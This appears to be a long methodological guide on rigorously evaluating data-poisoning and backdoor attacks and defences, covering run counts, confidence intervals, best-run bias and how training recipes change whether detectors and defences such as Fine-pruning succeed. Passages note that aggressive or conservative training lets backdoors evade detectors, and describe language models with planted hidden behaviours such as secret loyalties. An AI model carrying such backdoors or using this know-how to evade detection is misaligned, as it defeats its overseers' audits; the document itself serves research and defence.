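Suppose researchers had run only seed 1 in the invented table and reported set A's 80%. On seeds 2 and 3, set A averages 65% and the other three sets average about 48%. Set A is better than the others by about 17 points, but 15 points of the reported 80% came from luck with the seed. If set A had also averaged 48% on seeds 2 and 3, the researchers would have had no evidence that it was better. An attacker who trains the model could still publish the one from the 80% run, whatever the reason for its success.

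An average over several random sets of poisoned samples fairly describes what a careless attacker would achieve, but *Pick Your Poison* warns that it can greatly understate what a careful one would. A paper about the danger of an attack should therefore report both the random average and the result for a selected set on fresh seeds. A paper that compares two triggers should use the same selection method for both. Otherwise, a new trigger tested on selected images can beat an old one tested on random images without being a better trigger.

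## Calculating the uncertainty and the number of runs needed

A 10-point difference between two attacks means little unless the reader knows how much each result would change if someone repeated the experiment. The standard error measures this as the typical distance between a result and the average of endless repetitions. It depends on what the evaluator repeats, so testing more images on one model gives a different standard error from training more models.

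### Test images are no substitute for runs

Suppose a model gives the attacker's label to 9,000 of 10,000 triggered images. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, so the ASR of that model is very close to 90%. But all 10,000 images went through the same network, so the standard error doesn't account for differences between training runs. WaNet's reported ASR of 98.5% would have a standard error of about 0.13 points on 9,000 images, but a run with a different seed gave 63.6%.

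Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate these two kinds of variation. Applied to ASR, their model gives the variance of one run's result as

σ² + a(1 − a)/m,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, a is the ASR and m is the number of test images. More test images shrink only the second term. If σ is 10 points and a is 50%, the result of a single run has a standard deviation of 11.9 points with 60 test images, 10.2 with 600 and 10.0 with 10,000. Beyond a few hundred images, only more runs help.

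In Knopov and Shvai's simulations, 95% intervals that accounted only for the choice of test items contained the true difference between two methods about 53% of the time when seeds had a large effect. Averaging more runs didn't help, because the calculation still did not include the differences between runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language model training, likewise notes that its 200 test questions can't be counted as 200 independent seeds.

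### Yes-or-no trials

Some papers train a model, test it on one target and record a success or a failure. If N independent trials succeed with frequency p, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/N).

The standard error of a 92% success rate is 2.7 percentage points with 100 trials and 5.0 with 30. For a 69% success rate with 10 trials, it is 14.6 points. Ten trials is realistic, since the Hidden Trigger paper used that many on CIFAR-10.

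The "±" values in Schwarzschild and colleagues' tables are one standard error. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so 92% ± 2.7 gives roughly 87% to 97%. This method works badly with few trials or with rates near 0% or 100%. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software offers, is a better choice in those cases. For 7 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson interval is 40% to 89%.

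If every trial fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right. Schwarzschild and colleagues avoid this by setting p to 1/2 whenever there are fewer than five successes or failures. They therefore report 0 successes in 25 trials as 0% ± 10 and 100 successes in 100 trials as 100% ± 5. These values are upper limits on the standard error, but they don't give a range of plausible success rates.

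An exact bound is easy to calculate. An attack with true success rate p fails N times in a row with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N),

which is roughly 3/N. The limit is 26% after 10 failures, 11% after 25 and 3% after 100. An attack that failed in all of 10 trials could therefore still work a quarter of the time. If every trial succeeds, the same calculation gives a lower limit. Feature Collision's 1,099 successes in 1,099 trials put its success rate above 99.7%, but only for new targets on the same pre-trained network.

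### Intervals from a few runs

When each run yields its own ASR, the usual 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± t × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation between n runs. The multiplier t is 1.96 for a very large number of runs but 4.303 for three, because three values give a poor estimate of the spread.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, three runs with 22 altered examples had a mean ASR of 68.9% and a standard deviation of 21.7 points. This gives a confidence interval of ±54 points, or 15% to 123%. With 23 altered examples, the mean was 91.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so the interval is only ±6 points.

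Both intervals should probably be slightly wider. Lelle tested each adapter on 60 prompts, so a mean of 91.7% corresponds to 165 successes out of 180. The only success counts that match both the mean and the standard deviation are 54, 54 and 57 or 53, 56 and 56, and they match only if Lelle divided the sum of squared deviations by n instead of n − 1, which the t-interval requires. With three seeds, dividing by n − 1 makes the standard deviation 1.22 times as large, as *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) points out. The corrected standard deviations are 26.6 and 2.9 points, and the intervals are ±66 and ±7 points.

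The standard deviation of 2.9 points is smaller than the roughly 3.6 points that the choice of 60 prompts alone should produce. This can happen because all three adapters were tested on the same prompts, and models that succeed and fail on mostly the same prompts have similar ASRs. Knopov and Shvai found a stronger case of this effect among 25 language models tested on one set of film reviews. They recommend planning with the observed standard deviation between runs and not adding a separate term for the test items, which would have raised the number of runs needed from 5 to 20. Without that term, the conclusion applies only to the test set used.

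### How many runs to plan

To get an interval of ±h, an evaluator needs about

n = (t × s/h)²

runs. Since t depends on n, the easiest method is to try increasing values of n until the interval is narrow enough. With a standard deviation of 21.7 points, an interval of ±10 points needs about 21 runs. With the corrected 26.6 it needs about 30. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many runs.

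The standard deviation usually comes from a small pilot, which makes it unreliable. Knopov and Shvai measured the effect of this on planning, using 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seeds. They drew pilots of five runs per method and used the standard deviation from each pilot to plan an experiment intended to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good methods were equivalent. The actual chance was 60% to 66%. When they planned with an upper confidence limit for the variance instead, the chance rose to 78% to 80%.

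For a single attack and a pilot of five runs, the same kind of limit is about 1.56 times the pilot's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 10 points, the limit is 15.6 points, and the number of runs needed for an interval of ±10 points rises from 7 to 12. The standard deviation of an ASR can't exceed about 50 points, so roughly 100 runs are enough for ±10 points for any attack.

### Runs that either work or fail

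An interval that reaches 123% shows that the t-interval's assumptions don't fit the data. The t-interval assumes that results are spread symmetrically around the mean, but ASRs can cluster near 0% or 100%, or split between the two.

Suppose seven runs have an ASR of 98% and three have an ASR of 2%. The mean is 69% and the standard deviation is 46 points, although no run was near 69%. A reader who sees only "69 ± 46" can't distinguish this attack from one whose runs are spread evenly over a wide range. Listing the ten individual values shows the split. The evaluator can add that 7 of 10 runs exceeded 90%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 89% for that share. The evaluator should set the threshold before seeing the results, because otherwise they may pick one that makes the attack look better.

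A small experiment can also make an attack look more dependable than it is by missing the rare seeds on which the attack fails. In the collection of 1,000 networks, most accuracies were close together, but the worst was 8 points below the median. Ten runs have about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of including none of the worst 5% of seeds.

### Reporting the best run

The best of several runs is higher than a typical run, and the gap grows with the number of runs. If results scatter normally, the expected best of n runs lies above the mean by

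n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

standard deviations, where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives the general formula. For three runs the value is 0.85, as CBU statistics Wiki's *Quick formula for the expected value of a Normal order statistic* confirms. A table from the University of Washington gives 1.54 for 10 runs and 2.04 for 30. (Its entry for three runs, 0.346, is a misprint for 0.846.) The common approximation √(2 ln n) is too high for such small numbers, at 1.48 for three runs and 2.61 for 30.

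Reporting the best of 30 runs instead of the best of 3 raises the expected result by about 1.2 standard deviations. If two identical attacks each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the one with 30 runs will look about 12 points better on average.

The FUS curves gave random selection this head start, and the separate test with ten random runs gives a rough estimate of its size. The best of those runs was 0.9 points above their mean. The best of ten should be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If both methods had the same spread, random selection's head start was about 0.7 points, so FUS probably helped slightly more than the curves suggest.

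*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured this bias for random forests on 1,965 datasets. Reporting the best seed instead of the average raised AUC, a measure of how well a classifier separates two classes, by 0.012 with 5 seeds and by 0.026 with 100. The bias slightly more than doubled, as the calculation for normally distributed scores predicts. According to *Winning by Peeking* (2026), software that builds models automatically and reports its best test score seems to improve with more computing time partly because it gets more attempts.

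The normal calculation fails for attacks that either work or don't. If 30% of runs succeed, the best of three runs will be a success 66% of the time, and the best of 30 almost always will be. Choosing the best of many attacks or triggers creates the same bias as choosing the best seed, because sorting results "selects favorable noise along with ability" (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026).

Comparing averages avoids the problem. The best run still matters when the attacker trains and publishes the model, but both attacks then need the same number of attempts. *Show Your Work* (2019) explains how to estimate the expected best of n from a larger set of B results. After sorting the results from lowest to highest, the i-th one gets the weight

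(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n,

and the weighted sum is the estimate. For five runs with ASRs of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, the mean is 60% and the expected best of three is 84%. A paper with 30 runs of one attack and 3 of another can use this to put both on an equal footing.

### Comparing two attacks with the same seeds

If two attacks use the same seeds, target images and pool of images to alter, the evaluator can pair their runs and compare the results within each pair. Some targets are easier than others for any attack, and taking the difference within each pair removes that shared variation. Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark uses the same randomly chosen targets and pools of images for every attack.

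Here are invented ASRs for two attacks with three shared seeds:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 75% | 15 points |
| Attack B | 82% | 50% | 66% | 66% | 16 points |
| Difference | 8 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 point |

The paired interval for the difference is 9 ± 2.5 points. Treating the six runs as unrelated gives about 9 ± 35, which would hide the advantage completely. Real pairs rarely match this well. The variance of the difference is

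σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B,

where ρ is the correlation between the two attacks' results. With standard deviations of 15 points and ρ = 0.8, the difference has a standard deviation of 9.5 points, compared with 21.2 for unpaired runs, and the comparison needs about a fifth as many runs. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recommend pairing for this reason, though they give the unpaired standard deviation as σ_A + σ_B. That would be 30 points here, so it overstates the benefit.

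Sharing a seed doesn't guarantee that two models' scores will be more correlated. When Knopov and Shvai compared two training methods, the correlation between scores was 0.878 for models with the same seed and 0.876 for models with different seeds. The evaluator should check whether the paired differences vary less than unpaired ones, though pairing does little harm if they don't.

Three pairs are also too few for some tests. An exact sign test, which counts only how often each attack wins, can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three seeds, as *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) notes. This is because one of two equally good attacks would win all three comparisons a quarter of the time. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs, and with exactly six, the same attack must win every one.

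To plan a larger comparison, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests running a pilot of about 10 seeds and deciding the smallest difference worth detecting. An 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ requires about 7.85 × (s/Δ)² pairs, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If s is 15 points and Δ is 10, this gives 18 pairs, or about 20 after allowing for the uncertainty in s.

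A test with too few seeds can miss a real difference. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026), a test with 5 seeds found no significant difference between a new training method and its rivals, but a test with 15 seeds found one. In a simulation where the rivals' worst-case results were 1.5 times as bad as the new method's, the test detected the difference only 33% of the time with 5 seeds, compared with 69% with 10 and 84% with 15. In Bouthillier and colleagues' simulations, comparing one run of each method missed about 75% of meaningful improvements.

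Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't show that an attack works equally well under two recipes. To show that, the evaluator chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside it. If runs have a standard deviation of 15 points and the margin is ±10 points, the evaluator needs about 40 runs per recipe by Knopov and Shvai's formula, even if the recipes are truly equivalent.

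### Dividing a fixed number of runs

Suppose an evaluator can do 12 runs and wants to estimate the average ASR over random poison sets and seeds. In the previous section's invented example, the variance was 136 from poison sets, 21 from seeds and 60 from the remainder. The standard error depends heavily on how the evaluator combines poison sets and seeds across the 12 runs.

| Design for 12 runs | Standard error |
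|---|---|
| One poison set with 12 seeds | 11.9 points |
| Four poison sets, each with the same 3 seeds | 6.8 points |
| Twelve poison sets with one seed | 6.1 points |
| Twelve poison sets, each with its own seed | 4.3 points |

The design with a single poison set is also misleading, because its 12 results would vary little and suggest a standard error of only 2.6 points. That figure is correct for an attacker who submits this particular set, but not for the attack in general. Bouthillier and colleagues give the general formula. If k runs share a fixed choice and their results have variance V and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

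V/k + ((k − 1)/k)ρV.

As k grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second rises towards ρV. Here ρ is 136/217, or 0.63, so even unlimited seeds would leave a standard error of 11.7 points.

Changing everything at once is therefore the best way to estimate an average, although only a crossed design can show where the variation comes from. Bouthillier and colleagues found the same in five ordinary machine-learning tasks. When they varied only the initial weights, 100 runs estimated the average no more precisely than about two fully independent repetitions, each with its own search for training settings. When they varied the data, order, augmentation and weights together, 100 runs were as precise as 2 to 100 full repetitions, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours of computing, compared with 1,070 hours for 100 full repetitions.

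With two attacks and 24 runs, the evaluator can apply the same approach to 12 pairs of runs, one run per attack. Each pair gets a new seed and a new random choice of images, which both attacks share.

If pairing doesn't help, the number of runs for each setting should be proportional to its standard deviation. For two recipes with standard deviations of 20 and 5 points and a budget of 20 runs, ten runs each give a standard error of 6.5 points for the difference between their means. Using 16 runs for the noisier recipe and 4 for the other reduces it to 5.6. Most of the computing time should therefore go to runs in the transition zone, which are usually the noisiest.

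## Checking claims about stealth and defences under other settings

The training recipe affects how easily a defender can find or remove a backdoor, as well as how often the backdoor works. A claim that an attack evades a defence, or that a defence stops an attack, may therefore hold for only one recipe. When Abad and colleagues reran 16 defences, the results varied substantially between test setups.

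### Fine-pruning and the sunglasses backdoor

A backdoored network may recognise its trigger with neurons (internal units) that ordinary images hardly activate. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built a defence on this observation in *Fine-Pruning*. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the least active neurons in one of its last layers, and then fine-tunes the rest on clean images. On a face recognition network that identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person, this defence reduced the ASR from 100% to 0%, while clean accuracy stayed at 97.8%.

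Two years later, Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, repeated the sunglasses attack while varying the learning rate, batch size, initial weights, optimizer and image preprocessing. With these changes, fine-pruning lowered the ASR only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Siddharth Garg also co-wrote the paper that introduced fine-pruning.

Veldanda and Garg don't list the values they used, but *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the training settings for a sunglasses network with exactly the same ASR and clean accuracy. It is probably the same network. *NNoculation* also lists a variant, with a reference to the Fine-Pruning paper, that appears to use that paper's settings.

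| | Original test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Network | DeepID | Network in Network |
| Optimizer | Adam | Adadelta |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 1 |
| Pixel values | Raw | Divided by 255 |
| Batch size | 1,283 | 1,283 |
| Epochs | 200 | 200 |
| ASR after Fine-pruning | 0% | 95.97% |

If these are the right recipes, at least four things changed at once, and the comparison can't show which of them mattered.

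Veldanda and Garg argue that clean images also activated the backdoor's neurons in the new network, so pruning couldn't separate those neurons from the ones clean images use. This can't be the full explanation, because Liu and colleagues had deliberately built a face recognition network with the same property, and Fine-pruning still cut its ASR from 99.8% to 0%. They argued that fine-tuning can repair shared neurons because clean images activate them. The fine-tuning step must therefore have worked less well on the new network.

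The defence's settings were part of the reason. Veldanda, Liu and colleagues also optimised Fine-pruning as best they could, tested it on networks whose clean accuracy and ASR match those in the 2020 paper, and got very different results.

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR after Fine-pruning, 2020 | ASR after Fine-pruning, 2021 | Clean accuracy lost, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100.0% | 96.0% | 30.1% | 6.5 points |
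| Lipstick | 91.5% | 90.5% | 1.7% | 5.6 points |
| Post-it note | 99.8% | 99.7% | 24.1% | 3.2 points |
| Photo filter | 90.1% | 45.5% | 3.8% | 6.7 points |
| Two shapes together | 99.9% | 99.6% | 42.3% | 8.9 points |

In the 2020 tests, Fine-pruning lowered these networks' clean accuracy by less than one point. It removed much more of each backdoor when the defender accepted a larger loss of accuracy, though a loss of six points may be too much for many users. In 2018, Fine-pruning had removed the sunglasses backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy. The 2020 result shows that it no longer did so, but "Fine-pruning fails" is too strong a conclusion.

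### A defence that worked across several recipes

NNoculation, a defence by Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, doesn't rely on separate backdoor neurons. Its first stage retrains the suspect network on clean images and noisy copies of them. The defender tries several learning rates and noise levels, keeps the networks that lose at most about 3 points of clean accuracy, and picks the one trained with the highest learning rate. If several share that rate, the defender picks the one trained with the most noise. This choice requires no knowledge of the trigger.

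The first stage was tested on six networks trained with modified attacker recipes. The table also includes the two unmodified networks, whose changes were calculated from the main results.

| Trigger | Change to the attacker's recipe | Cut in ASR (points) | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | None | 64.8 | 3.7 |
| Sunglasses | Batch size 256 instead of 1,283 | 90.4 | 3.5 |
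| Sunglasses | One-step attack instead of two-step | 93.0 | 3.8 |
| Sunglasses | Adam, learning rate 0.001, raw pixels | 69.5 | 3.7 |
| Post-it note | None | 86.5 | 2.6 |
| Post-it note | Raw pixels | 66.0 | 3.5 |
| Post-it note | Learning rate 0.003 instead of 0.001 | 87.8 | 1.7 |
| Post-it note | SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 100 | 0.3 |

The paper's text gives the range for the six variants as 66.5 to 100 points, but the smallest value in its table is 66.0. Either way, the defence had a large effect under every recipe. It was less effective against the original sunglasses recipe than against any of the three variants, so the main result for that trigger didn't depend on a recipe that was easy to defend against.

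A cut of 66 points still leaves an ASR of about one third if the attack started near 100%. NNoculation therefore has a second stage. After deployment, it collects inputs on which the original and retrained networks disagree, learns from them what the trigger looks like, and retrains again. This brought the ASR of both unmodified networks to 0%, but the tests with modified recipes covered only the first stage. Six variants are also too few to establish a worst case, and nobody searched all the attacker's settings together for a recipe that NNoculation handles badly.

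The learning rate used for retraining mattered too. On the unmodified sunglasses network, the ASR after the first stage was 98.1% with neither the noise nor the higher learning rate, 75.3% with only the higher rate, and 35.2% with both. Anyone claiming that an attack survives fine-tuning should therefore test it at several learning rates, since a very low one may leave almost any backdoor in place.

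### Detectors and training intensity

A detector checks whether a finished model contains a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on models whose makers could choose the training settings. Two of them, PICCOLO and DBS, search for text that makes the model give the attacker's label. The third, Meta Classifier, compares summary statistics of the model's weights with those of known clean and backdoored models.

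On 70 backdoored models from a standard benchmark, PICCOLO detected 81%, and the other two detected 69% each. Yan and colleagues then fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on film reviews (SST-2) and on a hate speech dataset (HSOL). They used three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure) and three levels of what they call training intensity:

| Intensity | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
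|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | ASR reached 70% |

(The paper calls the last learning rate a second poison rate, which must be a slip.)

Aggressive and conservative training both made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. DBS and Meta Classifier did worse on aggressively trained models, and PICCOLO did worse on conservatively trained ones. The largest drop in detection rate was from 100% to 0%, for Meta Classifier on HSOL. PICCOLO found almost none of the moderately trained SST-2 models, so its detection rate there could not fall much further.

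Meta Classifier's failure is the easiest to explain, because it had learned from 100 models trained with typical settings, and aggressive training moved the weights much further than in any of those. Aggressive training also made the search for a trigger harder, because only the exact trigger worked and similar text gave the search little guidance.

The explanation for conservative training is less certain. Yan and colleagues report that the true trigger had a loss of about 5.0 in a conservatively trained model, compared with 0.6 in a moderate one, so it might not be identified as a trigger even if a search found it. But in a two-class task, every text that receives the attacker's label has a loss below 0.7, and the conservative models with this kind of trigger had average ASRs of 74% or more. For the mean loss to reach 5.0, the remaining texts would need an average loss of at least 17. The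 loss and the ASR may therefore have been measured with the trigger inserted in different ways.

These experiments show that detection depends on the recipe, but not which setting is responsible, because each alternative recipe changes several settings at once. The comparison of training intensities also includes only backdoored models. An evaluator should also train clean models with the same three recipes, because otherwise a detector that flags every unusually trained model would get an excellent score.

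### More poison can make a backdoor easier to remove

Many defence papers test high poison rates, which can make a backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned backdoored ResNet-18 models on clean CIFAR-10 images. This worked well against a patch attack at poison rates of 10% and 20%, but failed at 5% and below. At 1%, the attack success rate was 100% before fine-tuning and 99.83% after.

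They suggest that a network trained on many altered images represents them separately from ordinary images of the target class, while a network trained on few mixes the two. To test this, they reset the last layer to random weights, froze it and retrained the earlier layers, which forces the features to change. The patch attack's ASR at 1% fell to 3.2%, and clean accuracy dropped by about 3 points. The Clean-Label Backdoor's ASR was still 65% after the same treatment, so the explanation may not cover every attack equally well.

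Wu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning weakened a clean-label attack more at a poison rate of 10% than at 5%. But against several other defences, the ASR rose with the poison rate, partly because a filter that misses a fixed share of altered images lets more through when there are more of them. No single poison rate is the hardest for all defences, so evaluators need to test both low and high rates.

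### Equal success rates can hide different backdoors

Two models with an ASR of 100% may respond differently to the same defence. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that use tools such as email and file systems. The defender doesn't know the original backdoor's trigger, so they plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train it away, hoping that the first disappears too. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first in 56 of 100 cases.

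Another language model, the teacher, had written the examples that planted the first backdoor. Huang and colleagues took the five backdoors that had survived best in one set of tasks and planted them again with examples from a different teacher. Before the second backdoor was planted, the ASR was 100% with either teacher. The second backdoor then erased four of the five new versions, whereas the original versions had survived with ASRs of 54% to 77%.

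They conclude that the teacher strongly affects survival, but call this a tendency because there were so few cases. They also chose the five strongest survivors from single runs, so part of the difference may be luck. Repeating the runs with new seeds would show whether it is.

Detection of hidden behaviours that don't need a trigger also depends on how the model was trained. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator examine 56 language models with planted behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models whose training made the behaviour easiest to identify and 22.2% on those whose training made it hardest. Tools for looking inside the model raised the success rate by 6.7 percentage points on the easiest group but lowered it by 3.8 on the hardest. Testing only on the easiest group would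 therefore have favoured tools that made the investigator worse on the hardest.

### Testing success and evasion on the same models

An attack paper should measure ASR, clean accuracy and evasion on the same trained models. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, the rare-word trigger on HSOL had an average ASR of 100% after aggressive training and 79% after conservative training, but PICCOLO was generally worse at detecting conservatively trained models. A paper that combined the ASR from aggressive training with the evasion result from conservative training would be presenting results from different models as if they came from the same one.

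Normal behaviour must also be measured in the same runs. Huang and colleagues used an adapter to plant a backdoor triggered by requests in French. The ASR was 100% at learning rates of both 0.00003 and 0.0001, but the agent completed 65% of its ordinary tasks at the lower rate and only 4% at the higher one. Even without a detector, a user would quickly notice that the agent trained at the higher rate was broken.

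Using one recipe isn't enough if the paper reports each result separately. Suppose an evaluator trains ten models with different seeds. Seven have an ASR above 90%, and six pass the detector. The number that do both could be anything from three to six. In general, if a of n runs succeed and b evade, the number that do both lies between

max(0, a + b − n) and min(a, b).

The number of runs that both succeed and evade the detector may be near the lower limit if the detector mostly misses weak backdoors. The evaluator should therefore count the runs that pass every test, including clean accuracy. If the seven successes and six evasions came from different recipes, the limits wouldn't apply, and there might be no model that does both.

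As with ASR alone, the share of runs that pass matters if the attacker only supplies data, but an attacker who publishes a model may need only one that passes. A defence against an attacker who publishes models has to work on the training recipes that are hardest for it, because the defender does not control how the attacker trained the model.

The defender chooses the defence's settings without knowing the trigger. Researchers who choose how many neurons to prune by watching the attack success rate fall are using information that a real defender wouldn't have. Veldanda and Garg recommend optimising the attacker's settings against the defence and the defence's settings against the attack. For a fair result, the defence's settings should depend only on what the defender can measure, such as accuracy on clean images.

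## Reporting the result so that others can judge it

Many of the checks so far depend on facts that only a paper's authors know, such as how many recipes they tried and which images they altered. Abad and colleagues' survey of 183 defence papers gives some idea of how much of this information papers include.

### Current practice

About 80% of the surveyed papers came with source code. Code supplies many details missing from the text, but rarely the reasons for choosing a setting. Abad and colleagues found that the settings of most defences had been tuned by experiment, with no clear method for choosing them in a new situation. They therefore reran defences with the default values in the official code, which they think probably made several look worse than they could be. For comparisons, they advise using default settings for every method or giving every method the same tuning effort.

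Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet. The survey's conclusion says that 73% used only MNIST or CIFAR-10, which is a much stronger claim. This is probably a mistake, because most of the papers used three datasets.

The survey doesn't count how many papers repeated their runs, but it includes an experiment that shows why they should. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against a patch attack on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the images altered. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR varied strongly for more than half of them. They recommend reporting the mean with measures of spread such as the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The coefficient of variation suits ASRs badly. It is 100% for an ASR of 1 ± 1% and 11% for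 an ASR of 90 ± 10%, although the first attack fails reliably and the second is less predictable.

Attack papers differ widely in how they repeat runs. The table lists six papers from earlier sections that make clear how many runs they used and what changed between them. It leaves out vaguer papers, so it doesn't show what is typical.

| Attack paper | Runs per setting | What changed | Spread shown |
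|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues (2018), CIFAR-10 | 30 | Target image | Share of successes only |
| Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) | 50 | Target image | Share of successes only |
| *Dark Distillation* (2025) | 10 | Seed | Standard deviation |
| Souly and colleagues (2025), models trained from scratch | 3 | Seed | Lowest and highest run |
| Tajalli and colleagues (2026) | 1, but 5 for two attacks | Seed | Only for those two attacks |
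| Lelle (2026) | 3 in the transition zone, 1 at most other counts | Seed and altered examples together | Standard deviation |

The two older papers have the most runs, but those runs all started from the same trained networks. A paper that reports "30 runs" therefore also needs to state what was new in each run.

### What to report

An attack paper should include the following, in the main text or an appendix.

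1. **The threat model, and who chooses each setting.** The same batch size can be a fair choice for an attacker who trains the model and a favourable setting for one who only supplies data.

2. **The full recipe next to a standard one.** This includes details that often appear only in code, such as whether the program adds the trigger before or after augmentation.

3. **The clean accuracy of unpoisoned models under both recipes.** One clean model isn't enough. In the results of Abad and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on unaltered ImageNet images reached 57.7%, while the average for each of the five attacks was between 63.8% and 65.2%. Poisoning is unlikely to improve a network by six points, so something else probably differed between the runs. A reader who took 57.7% as the baseline could miss a real loss of accuracy.

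4. **How the authors chose the settings, and how many they tried.** A recipe that gave the highest ASR out of 18 is weaker evidence than one fixed in advance. The count should include abandoned attempts, and the paper should say how much tuning the rival attacks received.

5. **The ASR with standard augmentation.** Readers need this even if the main experiments leave augmentation out, because most victims who train image classifiers will use it.

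6. **Results for several seeds and several poison sets, varied separately.** Otherwise a lucky seed can look like a good choice of images.

7. **The result of every run, including failures, with its clean accuracy.** Averages can hide broken models. When Abad and colleagues applied a defence called Neural Attention Distillation to ImageNet models, the average ASR was 50% even without any altered images. Clean accuracy was 0.1%, which is what guessing achieves with a thousand classes. The likely explanation is that the defence destroyed the models, and that about half of them then gave every image the attacker's label while the others never did.

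8. **The ASR at several poison counts.** At least one count should be in the transition zone, where a change of recipe or seed shows most clearly.

9. **The code, the altered examples and their positions in the dataset.** With the exact poison set, another team can train new victims on it and measure how much of the result came from the original seed. The BackdoorBench website already offers this kind of download. For each configuration, Wu and colleagues provide the poisoned training and test data and the trained model.

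### A weak result and a full one

The following attack and all its numbers are invented. The attacker supplies only data and alters 500 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images. A paper might report the result like this:

> The attack achieves an ASR of 96% with a poison rate of 1%, and clean accuracy falls by only 0.2 points.

A full version of the same result would be:

> With 500 altered images (1%) and a standard recipe, the ASR averages 61% over four random poison sets and three victim seeds, and ranges from 9% to 91%. With the recipe used to develop the attack, the best of 18 recipes we tried, it averages 90% and ranges from 78% to 96%.

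A table can then supply the rest.

| | Development recipe | Standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer and learning rate | Adam, 0.001 | SGD with momentum, 0.1 |
| Epochs | 50 | 200 |
| Augmentation | None | Flips and crops |
| Recipes tried | 18, chosen by ASR | 1, fixed in advance |
| Clean accuracy, unpoisoned (3 runs) | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| Clean accuracy, poisoned (12 runs) | 86.6% | 94.6% |
| Mean ASR, 250 altered images (3 runs) | 64% | 12% |
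| Mean ASR, 500 altered images (12 runs) | 90% | 61% |
| Mean ASR, 1,000 altered images (3 runs) | 99% | 93% |

The individual ASRs for the standard recipe and 500 images, in per cent, are:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 91 | 84 | 89 | 88 |
| Set B | 72 | 35 | 64 | 57 |
| Set C | 80 | 58 | 78 | 72 |
| Set D | 43 | 9 | 32 | 28 |

Both short statements are true, since 96% was the best of the twelve runs with the development recipe. But the first would lead a reader to expect the attack to work almost every time, whereas the ASR ranges from 9% to 91% when the victim uses the standard recipe. The loss of 0.2 points doesn't include the roughly eight points that the victim loses by using the development recipe.

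Some of the results in the full version favor the attack. They show that 1,000 images are enough under a standard recipe, which the short version couldn't show. They also show that set A worked with all three seeds. If set A also works with new seeds, an attacker who can test poison sets in advance might do much better than 61%.

The average of 61% is a rough estimate because it comes from only four poison sets. The set averages alone imply a standard error of about 13 points. Printing the twelve values lets readers calculate this, or use another method if they disagree with the authors' choice.

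The whole report takes 42 runs, 21 for each recipe, in addition to the 18 recipes tried during development. A team that can't do all of these runs should probably cut the extra runs with the development recipe first, because the standard recipe better represents how a victim would train.

### Can a benchmark serve as the standard recipe?

With a shared benchmark, authors don't have to choose standard training settings themselves, and it is harder for them to pick settings that favour an attack. BackdoorBench is the natural candidate for image classifiers. Wu, Chen and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 settings in *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* as SGD with momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005, batches of 128 images and 100 epochs. Most attacks use a cosine learning rate schedule. The list doesn't give the classifier's initial learning rate, so anyone copying the settings has to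 find it in the code.

The attacks don't all use exactly the same recipe either. WaNet has its own schedule, which first cuts the learning rate at epoch 100. If WaNet also trained for the listed 100 epochs, its learning rate never fell, while the rate for the simple patch attack did. A difference between the two attacks' ASRs could then come partly from the schedule.

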